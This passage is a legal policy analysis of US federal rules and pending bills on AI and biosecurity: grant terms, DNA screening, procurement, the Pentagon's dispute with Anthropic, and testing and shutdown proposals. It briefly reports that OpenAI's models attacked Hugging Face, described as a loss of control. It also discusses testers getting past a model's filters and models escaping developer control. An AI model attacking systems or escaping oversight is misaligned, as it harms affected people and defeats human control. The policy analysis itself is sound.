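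Grant terms can take effect quickly, with less warning than Congress would usually give before imposing a nationwide duty. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its first notice two days after the order (NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). On 18 June 2025, it told institutions to review all their funded projects and report any dangerous gain-of-function work by 30 June, 12 days later (Elliott, 2025).

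The order called for a permanent policy within 120 days, but the administration released it on 28 July 2026, almost 15 months after the order. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It allows funding for "potential" gain-of-function research only after an independent federal panel reviews the project. The policy can apply to any biological agent, whereas earlier policies relied mainly on lists of pathogens.

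Before applying for funding, the lead researcher must state in writing whether the project falls into either category, and an official at the institution must certify the application. The panel may audit up to 25% of statements that a project falls into neither category. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, notes that institutions must evaluate all their life sciences research, including work that nobody previously thought risky.

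The definitions call for judgment, and researchers will sometimes make honest mistakes, which should not lead to triple damages. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that liability depends on what the defendant actually believed. A researcher who believed a project was covered but wrote that it was not could therefore be liable even if the definition was ambiguous.

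The policy gives agencies until 16 January 2027 to add its terms to their awards. Until an agency has issued its guidance and the new review system exists, the 2025 suspension of risky research continues. As of 4 December 2026, federally funded laboratories are therefore under binding restrictions, although some of the new review procedures may not yet apply to them.

### How the policy treats computer-only research

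The July policy applies if a proposal includes plans to create or modify a biological agent in a way that would count as dangerous or potential gain-of-function research, even if the design came from a computer. But it does not prohibit "purely computational" research, including developing models and using them to design new biological agents, unless the work involves an entity of concern.

The policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, so a researcher whose project is purely computational, such as training a genome model, must still evaluate the project and make the written statement. In most cases the researcher can truthfully state that the project is not gain-of-function research, because the definition of gain-of-function research requires research "with a biological agent". An agent is a physical organism, infectious material or a component of one, and a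 sequence file is none of these.

This distinction is defensible because many computer-generated designs do not work, and a ban on designing new agents could restrict researchers who design vaccines or harmless viruses for gene therapy. But a researcher can publish a model and lose control of it. A privately funded laboratory could then download the model and build what it designs without following the policy. The policy tells researchers to consider "informational" risks, but it does not say what a model developer should do about them.

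The exception for entities of concern covers research in a country of concern, such as China, and research anywhere outside the United States by a listed institution or person. Federal money therefore cannot pay for a protein model that an American university develops with a partner laboratory in Beijing.

This is a binding restriction on developing AI models, but it does not depend on what the model can do. It would allow funding for a model of human viruses built by a team working entirely in Boston, but not for a harmless model of laundry enzymes built with a partner in Beijing.

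The White House science office will also convene an interagency group to monitor developments in AI and biology (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). Convening this group does not place any duty on developers.

### Example: one grant to train a model, another to build its designs

Suppose a team at an American university applies for $2 million to train a model on the genomes of viruses that infect mammals, and plans to publish the weights. A second team applies for a grant to make 12 influenza virus variants designed by the model, to find out whether existing vaccines would still work against them.

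| Stage | Training the model | Building the designs |
|---|---|---|
| Written statement | Probably that the work is not gain-of-function research | That the work may be potential gain-of-function research |
| Review before funding | The agency checks the statement | A university committee assesses the risks, then the federal panel reviews the project, ideally within 90 days |
| Duties during the project | Keep checking whether the work has become risky | Follow an approved risk plan; stop at once and report within 24 hours if the work may be dangerous gain-of-function research |
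| Duty to test the model or restrict its weights | None | None, unless the risk plan includes one |

The second team may not get its funding. If the variants have a substantial risk of escaping vaccines and could cause serious harm, the project is dangerous gain-of-function research, and precautions cannot make it eligible. To qualify, the team would have to change the experiment, perhaps by using a harmless part of the virus. The first team could publish its model's weights as soon as training ended.

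The risk plan is the part of the policy most likely to produce an AI biosecurity control. Its safeguards can include strict cybersecurity and limits on transferring technology or sharing information. If the second team planned to retrain the model on its laboratory results, the federal panel could recommend that the new weights stay private. If the agency then made that a term of the grant, the team could lose its funding for publishing the weights. That grant term would pass the six-question test, but it would cover only one project. The policy also does not direct the panel to consider AI models.

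The university might also pay for the laboratory work with private money. Because it receives federal life sciences funding, it would have to report any dangerous or potential gain-of-function research to its main funding agency every year. The policy encourages the university to stop dangerous gain-of-function research but does not require it to. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation.

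The policy's definition of a research institution includes corporations, so an AI company that accepts a federal grant to develop a biology model must follow the same rules as a university. For computer-only work, the company must complete the evaluation and the written statement and avoid entities of concern.

### Why the DNA screening policy does not bind AI developers

The White House's National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, released on 5 November 2026, uses the same kind of funding terms. Recipients of federal life sciences money, and those they pass it on to, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with government-verified software. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy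 covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an institution that violates the policy can lose its funding and up to five years of eligibility.

Grantees must follow the policy, but it regulates purchases, so a company that releases a protein design model has no duty under it, even if the model's designs are hard for screening software to recognise.

The purchasing rules are also not yet fully in force and will take effect in stages until October 2027. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, written for research institutions, describes the purchasing duty as a future requirement.

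### Limits on federally held biological data

A government that cannot regulate a model directly might still control the data used to train it. Existing federal limits on data mostly protect privacy and keep Americans' genetic data away from foreign rivals.

NIH holds large collections of human genetic data that researchers can use only with its approval. In 2025 it warned that generative AI models trained on this data might leak it, and restricted researchers from sharing those models outside the approved project. The rule limits the release of biological AI models, and a researcher who breaks it can lose access to the data. But it exists to protect the people who gave their DNA, so it would not cover a model trained on public data, even if that model could design a dangerous virus.

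Executive Order 14117, signed in 2024, addresses foreign access to sensitive personal data, including human genomic data. The Justice Department's regulations under the order restrict certain transactions that would give China and other countries of concern access to large amounts of this data. The regulations apply to private companies as well as federal grantees.

Pathogen genomes matter more for biological weapons, and the government publishes many of them in GenBank, the NIH sequence database, which is open to anyone. Evo 2's developers chose to leave viruses that infect humans out of its training data, and no federal data rule appears to have required this. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend a federal office for biological data and wider access controls on high-risk datasets. Controls would be much less useful for genomes that thousands of people have already downloaded, but they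 could be useful for new data, especially laboratory results that link a genetic change to how dangerous a virus is.

### Federal rules on buying AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the main White House memoranda on AI purchasing in 2025. The memoranda instruct agencies, so their requirements bind a vendor only once an agency writes them into a contract.

Memorandum M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, comes closest to a biological testing rule. It requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and keep a person in charge. AI counts as high-impact if an agency relies on its output for certain important decisions or actions, and the memorandum presumes that these include work on hazardous biological agents. An Agriculture Department laboratory that used a model to choose which pathogen variants to study would probably have to test the model first.

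That test would check whether the model was reliable enough for the laboratory's work. It would not check whether a member of the public could use the same model to make a weapon, and it would not delay the model's release. The department would probably not have to run a high-impact test if it used the model only to draft emails.

The companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, is mostly about competition, privacy and control of government data. A third memorandum, M-26-04, requires contracts for language models to cover truthfulness and political neutrality. None of the three requires vendors to test whether a model can help with biological weapons or to filter its answers about pathogens.

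The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, proposed a standard AI clause in March 2026 that would bind vendors only once it appeared in their contracts. The draft did not require biological testing, and parts of it could have weakened existing safeguards. It would have given the government the right to use a model for any lawful purpose and barred refusals based on the vendor's discretionary policies. A federal virologist blocked by a biology filter could have argued that the filter broke the contract. The vendor might have replied that the filter was no longer discretionary because its published framework under SB 53 required it.

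Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys. These concern dangers such as tampering, supply-chain weaknesses and theft of the technology. Better protection against theft has some value for biosecurity, since someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's filters. But the section does not require a vendor to find out what information about pathogens the model can provide. The 2027 act was still unresolved in mid-November and does not appear to have become law by 4 December.

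The 2026 act also contains the BIOSECURE Act, which, despite its name, concerns foreign suppliers. It restricts agencies, contractors and grantees from using federal money for equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern", according to K&L Gates' *BIOSECURE Act* (2026). OMB must publish the first list of those companies by 18 December 2026, so the restrictions do not yet apply to any of them. The restrictions might eventually cover a biological AI model sold by a listed company, but because of who sold it, regardless of how safe the model was.

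Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommended in August 2026 that biosecurity compliance become a condition of federal research funding. Funding for laboratory work already carried some such conditions. The July policy and Executive Order 14292 tie funding to rules on dangerous experiments, and institutions that take NIH money for genetic engineering have long had to follow the agency's safety guidelines. The recommendation does identify a gap for AI developers, because neither the research terms nor the purchasing rules make biological testing of a model a general condition of federal money.

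### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A dispute in early 2026, though unrelated to biology, showed how much pressure the government can exert as a customer. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Trump told agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

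The Pentagon relied on two statutes. 10 U.S.C. § 3252 lets it exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems because an adversary might sabotage or subvert those systems. 41 U.S.C. § 4713 covers a wider range of federal technology purchases. Hegseth went further in his announcement and said no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Neither statute clearly gives him that power. A more natural reading is that a defence contractor may not use Claude in work the designation covers, but can use it for other customers.

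Even on that reading, the effect extends well beyond the lost contract, because it gives the company's customers a reason to leave, which an ordinary fine doesn't. A contractor that uses Claude to write software for both the Pentagon and private customers would have to separate the two kinds of work, and might find it easier to drop Claude altogether.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the statutes have different routes for review. On 26 March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation under the first statute and Trump's instruction to agencies, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its speech. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the second statute while it considered the case, and scheduled argument for May. The two rulings, both provisional,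 left Anthropic partly excluded, though later decisions may have changed this.

Courts have also intervened over another Pentagon list, which names Chinese military companies. In August 2026, a federal judge ordered the Pentagon to temporarily remove WuXi AppTec, a Chinese contract research company, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). The Pentagon can list the company again. An exclusion can seriously harm a company before a court reviews it, but the government's discretion is not unlimited.

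The Anthropic case matters for biosecurity mainly because the government was trying to remove a developer's restrictions. Officials could use the same purchasing power to make a company add a biology filter or remove one. Anthropic kept its restrictions and went to court, so the threat of exclusion did not change its policy, at least in the short term.

### Should biological testing be a condition of federal contracts?

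Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the law to require biosecurity evaluations before a model's release. Preferences in federal purchasing would be one reward for companies that go further, for example by hiring independent auditors. Under a stricter approach to purchasing, a contract could allow the government to buy a model only if qualified outsiders tested whether it could help with biological weapons before its public release, and only if the vendor gives the results to CAISI.

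Such a clause would satisfy the first five questions of the test because it would be a contract term that binds an AI supplier, explicitly covers biological risk, requires testing, and can be enforced by the agency and the Justice Department. It would probably deter violations more strongly than the state laws. If a company falsely certified the tests and was paid $50 million, the government could seek up to $150 million if it proved that the model was worthless to the government. If the model worked, the government's loss would be smaller, but its claim could still far exceed the $1 million penalty under SB 53.

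The president might not need Congress to require biosecurity testing of AI models that the government buys. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 lets the president set purchasing policies that promote economy and efficiency, and in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979) the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order that made contractors follow wage and price standards. But in *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), another appeals court found that the statute probably did not authorise a COVID-19 vaccine requirement for contractors' staff. Testing a product that the government is buying is much more closely linked to the purchase than vaccinating the people who make it. A condition that covered every model a company makes, including those it doesn't sell to the government, would be harder to defend.

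The proposal would have less effect on companies that sell little to the government. A $200 million contract is only 2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual sales. But the largest developers already test their models for biological risk, so accepting the condition would be a small burden. It would mainly make it expensive for them to stop testing or to misreport the results.

Procurement terms would miss most biological AI models, because universities make most of them and many give them away. A research funding term would fit those developers better. For example, a team that used federal money to train a model on viruses that infect humans could be required to assess the model before publishing its weights, and to keep them private if reviewers found a serious risk. The July policy already has most of the necessary procedures, including a written statement, a university committee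 and a federal panel. The term could apply only to models trained on certain pathogen data, which would spare the many researchers who work on enzymes or small drug molecules.

Either condition would need a clear standard. A clause requiring "appropriate biological testing" would lead to the same vague promises as the state laws, and a vendor facing triple damages would have even more reason to keep its certification vague. CAISI could write the tests, but agencies would have to update them as models improved and decide which results should prevent a purchase. The clause would also have to cover the public version of the model. Otherwise, a vendor could test a heavily filtered government version and sell a less restricted one to everyone else.

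A condition created by executive policy would also be easy to reverse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative makes this point about DNA screening policy, which a future administration could revise without a vote in Congress. The same would be true of a testing clause, and officials who found a safeguard inconvenient could waive it for their own purchases.

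## Bills in Congress and federal moves against state AI laws

Congress does not appear to have enacted any bill on AI testing as of 4 December 2026, and a bill binds no one until it is enacted. Bills that have not passed when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced in the next Congress. A bill to create an AI Safety Review Office lapsed this way in January 2025. The office would have overseen frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power.

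In December 2025, without waiting for Congress, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not void any of those laws, so large developers must still follow the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53. Some of the bills in Congress would override SB 53.

### Where the bills stand

Two bills centre on government testing before release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers put their most powerful models through an Energy Department testing programme. The American AI Security Act, which Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would assign the testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service.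 MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that the second bill went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It combines safety frameworks like California's with outside assessment and a federal power to suspend a model. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On the same day, Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require a "kill switch" in the most powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

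Anthropic has written its own bill and privately shown it to lawmakers, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October, citing Politico. No member of Congress appears to have introduced it.

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so it is usually the last chance for bills like these. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the AI provisions that lawmakers discussed adding in November concerned chip exports. They included none of the testing or shutdown proposals.

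The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which sometimes appears in lists of AI biosecurity bills, would make suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders and customers, but it would not require anyone to test or restrict an AI model.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But Trump can veto a bill, and he has dismissed calls to slow AI as coming from "negative forces", according to CNA. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

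### The five designs compared

| Proposal | Developers covered | Biological wording | Test | Who could stop a model | Penalty | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Those with a system trained above 10^26 FLOP | Weaponisation by foreign adversaries or terrorists; does not seem to name biology | Energy Department testing | Nobody because of a bad result, but a developer that refuses testing may not release | At least $1 million a day | No override apparent |
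| FRONTIER Act | Those with a model above 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties for bigger companies | Help with a biological weapon that is not publicly available | Developer's own assessments, plus a licensed assessor for the biggest companies | Commerce Secretary, if the risk is imminent | $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Overrides state duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting |
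| American AI Security Act | Those with "covered foundation models", under rules from Commerce | Capabilities that could assist with biological weapons | NSA review before release, for 30 days plus up to 30 more | NSA, through its recommendations, unless it misses the deadline | None reported | None reported |
| Shutdown bill | Chosen by the cybersecurity agency CISA | None reported | None reported | Homeland Security, in an emergency | $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch, $20 million a day for defying an order | None reported |
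| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers | Creation or release of a biological weapon | Developer's tests, plus registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | None reported | Overrides some state laws on the same three subjects as the FRONTIER Act |

The American AI Security Act comes closest to requiring biological testing with consequences. The NSA would examine whether a model could assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. The bill would meet the six-question test more clearly than any current law if Congress enacted it and Commerce issued the rules.

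The AI Risk Evaluation Act, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, would require testing of advanced AI systems but would not set a result that models must achieve. It covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system. A developer that took part in the testing programme and gave the Department of Energy the information it requested could still release a model that performed badly. The department would meanwhile propose a permanent oversight system to Congress, so the bill is best understood as a way to gather evidence before deciding on stricter rules.

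The shutdown bill may not cover biological misuse. Its sponsors introduced it days after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and Roll Call describes the emergency as a loss of control. CISA would decide which incidents count. A model that follows an attacker's instructions to help grow a virus is still under someone's control, so the department could not order the company to shut it down unless CISA's rules covered misuse.

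### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adopts much of California's SB 53, including the definition of a frontier model and the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Its biological wording differs slightly, because SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, while the federal bill covers assistance "that is not publicly available". Under the federal bill, a company could therefore not defend itself by arguing that its model's advice, though not publicly available, was only as good as a graduate student's.

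The bill has three tiers of developer. Anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A company is a large developer if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for a very large developer are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

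These tiers would cover some companies that California's law does not. A start-up that had spent $2 billion on training and earned $60 million would be a large developer under the bill, but its revenue is too low for SB 53's framework duty. A laboratory that spent the same amount and sold almost nothing would still not be covered, because the bill requires both revenue and spending.

Large developers would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework, as in California. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for these frameworks by regulation, after inviting public comments. The Under Secretary could, for example, require every framework to include a test of whether the model helps novices with laboratory work on viruses. This would address the main weakness of the state laws, which let each company choose how much to promise.

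Large developers would also need an annual compliance audit much like Illinois'. Very large developers would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether their framework and safeguards are good enough. The assessor would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to describe how it would respond to the assessor's recommendations, and the assessor would have seven days after that to give an opinion on whether the planned response was adequate.

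The bill does not clearly require the company to carry out the recommendations. It penalizes a company for failing to hire an assessor, give access or file its responses. It also requires Commerce to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but that may mean only action against assessors. An adverse opinion would pressure a company mainly because officials, and eventually the public, would learn of it.

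The stronger power is the emergency order, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Wilfully defying an order would be a crime punishable by up to 10 years in prison. SB 53 gives no official the power to issue such orders.

### Example: a worrying biological result under two of the bills

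Suppose a company with $8 billion in revenue and $20 billion in AI spending over three years finishes a general-purpose model on 1 March. The company's virologists find that the model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, and outside testers get past its filters in an afternoon. The company still wants to release the model.

Under the American AI Security Act, the company would have to give the NSA access to the model, its safety tests and its release plans. If access began on 1 March, the review would run until 31 March, or 30 April with the extension. If the NSA recommended a stronger filter and identity checks for users who ask about pathogens, and the company needed until 20 May to build them, the release would generally have to wait until then. But if the NSA had not finished the required review by 30 April, the company could release the model with the weak filters.

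Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could release the model on 1 March if it published its test results and the release did not violate its framework. If the company had promised in its framework not to release a model with such a result, it would face penalties of up to $1 million a day and a possible injunction for releasing it. A vaguer framework might allow the release, depending on Commerce's minimum requirements.

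The assessor might then conclude that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary. If the Secretary issued a provisional order on 10 March, it would take effect at once and last up to 45 days. The company would have until 20 March to request a hearing. If it requested one on that day, the Secretary would have to decide by 19 April and would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order issued on 20 April would last until 19 July, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Defying the final order for 10 days could cost the company $100 million.

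The result may depend on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, the danger has to exist now, but nobody has to be planning an attack. The company would argue that Congress meant emergencies, and that a bad test result isn't an emergency when there is no known attacker. A court could accept either reading. Under the company's reading, Commerce could almost never act on test results alone, and by the time it learned of a plot, the attacker might already have the advice.

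If the NSA finished its review on time, the review would therefore handle this model better than the FRONTIER Act, which would be better suited to a danger discovered only after release.

### Capacity, clearances and delay

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Without clearances, private testers usually cannot see intelligence about which groups want biological weapons and what is holding those groups back. That intelligence would help them decide what to look for. But most of the knowledge needed to judge a model's advice on growing a virus is in universities and is not secret.

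The NSA specializes in codes, communications and hacking, so it would have to borrow biologists from elsewhere in government. The Energy Department is a more natural choice for this kind of test because its national laboratories already employ biologists and weapons specialists. CAISI would also be a more natural choice than the NSA. Gottheimer's bill involves Commerce and the Pentagon in writing the rules, and they could bring in other agencies.

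Reviews could also take months each year. Anthropic released versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of its Fable model between June and November 2026. NSA review of all three would have taken between 90 and 180 days in total. The bill covers substantial modifications as well as new models, so a developer might have to wait for review before replacing a faulty biology filter, unless Commerce wrote an exception for urgent fixes.

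Delay costs less than these figures suggest if the developer can do other work in the meantime. SecureBio had about three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release. A 30-day government review would not take much longer than that, but a 60-day review would.

A company may release its model if the agency misses the deadline, so officials can't block a product by doing nothing. This rule also makes the control weakest when the agency is overworked. Congress once used a similar default for new industrial chemicals, which manufacturers could start making if the Environmental Protection Agency did not act in time. In 2016 Congress changed the law to require a finding from the agency first. As a compromise for AI, Congress could keep the default for most models but require a decision for any model that had crossed a biological threshold in the developer's own tests.

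### How much risk would be acceptable?

The FRONTIER Act would ask assessors whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a sensible question, but nobody can answer it with much confidence. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits, and a pandemic started with its help would cost $10 trillion. If the chance of that pandemic is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is:

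$10 trillion × 1/1,000 = $10 billion

The model would pass, but at a probability of 1 in 300 the expected harm would be about $33 billion and it would fail. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices was inconclusive, so an assessor could not honestly choose between the two probabilities.

The standard also compares the model's total benefits with its total risk, so a developer could meet it while skipping a cheap precaution. If the $20 billion model carried $10 billion in expected harm, and a $5 million filter would halve that harm, the company could still leave the filter out. Negligence law would be more demanding, because it compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Commerce could fix this in its minimum requirements by making developers adopt any safeguard that clearly costs less than the harm it prevents.

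Anthropic's draft has a narrower trigger. It would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. This gives developers more certainty, but the word "imminent" causes the same problem as in the FRONTIER Act.

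### Capture and political misuse

Developers would pay the assessors under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, which would give assessors a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the FRONTIER Act would allow Commerce to license only assessors that have shown their independence from the AI industry. An assessor could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice. But the bill would also protect licensed assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct.

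Anthropic has an interest in the rules it drafted. Its June policy framework would cover only companies that develop very large models and either have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). That covers Anthropic and spares small companies, so the draft doesn't look like an attempt to burden smaller rivals. The clearest benefit to Anthropic is that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before stopping a model, and no other agency could suspend one. In June 2026, Commerce took Anthropic's models offline for 18 days with an export control letter that no judge had approved.

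Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. Going to a judge first would be slower than issuing an order directly, though courts can grant temporary orders within hours when the evidence is strong. That step would also make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike, which is a real concern after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

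The FRONTIER Act relies on other safeguards. The Secretary would have to give written reasons, send each order to Congress within three days and publish final orders. Developers could challenge a final order in court, but until it replaced the provisional order, they could challenge the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A company might therefore lose its product for up to 45 days without ordinary court review.

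The bill would also make the emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer use an export control letter for that purpose. It might still send one for a different reason, such as the one it gave in June, the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the model. A court would then have to decide whether the stated reason was the real one.

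### Published weights and small biological models

For open models, a review before release is much more valuable than an emergency power to suspend the model, which is of little use once the weights are public. The FRONTIER Act extends an emergency order to fine-tuned versions of a model and to new models trained on its answers, but the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep running them. The bill treats publishing the weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment and report, but the developer would make that assessment itself.

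Critics of compulsory review can argue that it would push users toward foreign open models that no US agency has examined. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act, a separate bill, would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices. It would not stop anyone else from using them, and it has no biological test.

The bigger omission is specialised biological models. The FRONTIER Act covers only foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 45 times the estimated training compute of Evo 2. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise that threshold but not lower it, so if a model a hundred times smaller proved able to design a dangerous virus, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

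The sponsors would let officials only raise the threshold so that they can release companies from the law as computing gets cheaper, but cannot regulate thousands of university researchers. This is a poor fit for biology, where data may matter more than compute. The AI Risk Evaluation Act uses the same threshold, though it appears to let the Energy Department propose a new definition for Congress to approve. The American AI Security Act may or may not have the same problem, because the Commerce Department would write the rules on which foundation models it covers.

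A better approach would be to cover models trained on certain pathogen data separately, with a light duty for developers to assess them before publishing their weights. The 2023 executive order set a precedent by using a lower threshold for biological models. None of the five proposals appears to include such a rule.

### Executive Order 14365

Congress has repeatedly considered overriding state AI laws but has not done so. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That November, Republicans tried again to override state laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December.

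The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Justice Department announced the task force to its staff on 9 January 2026. Its memo said lawsuits could argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is overridden by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

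In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". As a request, it has no legal force. In July the Federal Trade Commission invited comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Even a final policy statement would not bind a state or a court.

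### Why an executive order cannot void a state law

Under the Constitution, the Constitution itself, federal statutes and treaties are supreme over state law. An executive order is not, so it can override state law only if the president is using a power that Congress or the Constitution has given him. President George W. Bush told state courts to follow a judgment of the International Court of Justice, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that Texas did not have to obey, because no statute or treaty had given the president that authority. Trump's case for overriding state AI laws by executive order would be weaker than Bush's, since no international obligation is involved.

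Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with the Airline Deregulation Act, in which Congress prohibited states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. The task force has no such statute to enforce. It has to challenge state laws in court, and a state law stays in force until a judge blocks it or the state repeals it.

A state AI law could lose its force in several ways:

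- Congress could pass a statute that expressly overrides it.
- A federal agency could issue a valid regulation that conflicts with it. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an agency can do this only within the authority Congress has given it.
- A court could find that a developer cannot obey both the state law and a federal one, or that the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.
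- A court could find that the law violates the Constitution, for example by compelling speech.

The conflict argument looks weak against the three state laws on frontier models. No federal law forbids a company to publish a safety framework and follow it. The government might argue that Trump deliberately made federal testing voluntary in his June 2026 order, so states must not make anything compulsory. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), blocking a lawsuit over a missing airbag because a federal safety standard had deliberately let manufacturers choose between types of restraint. But that standard was a binding regulation under an act of Congress, and the June order is neither a regulation nor based on a statute about AI safety.

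The interstate commerce argument has also become harder to make since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from closely confined pigs, although most of the farms affected were in other states. A state can generally regulate products sold within its borders if it does not favour local companies. California, New York and Illinois apply the same rules to developers wherever they are based, except that New York exempts academic research at its own universities. A challenger might attack that exemption.

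### The lawsuits so far

The Justice Department's best-known AI case concerned Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and the department joined the case, arguing that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). In May, before any court had ruled on the challenges, Colorado replaced the law with a milder one. The case therefore set no precedent, but the lawsuits may have helped the administration get what it wanted.

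The equal protection argument would not apply to biological risk, because a duty to assess whether a model helps with weapons does not classify anyone by race or sex. As of 4 December 2026, no federal suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois audit law appears to be public.

The administration has also used political pressure. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on safety plans for frontier models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it failed in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back. Like an executive order, a letter cannot void a state law, but it can help stop a state from passing one.

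### The preemption clauses in the bills

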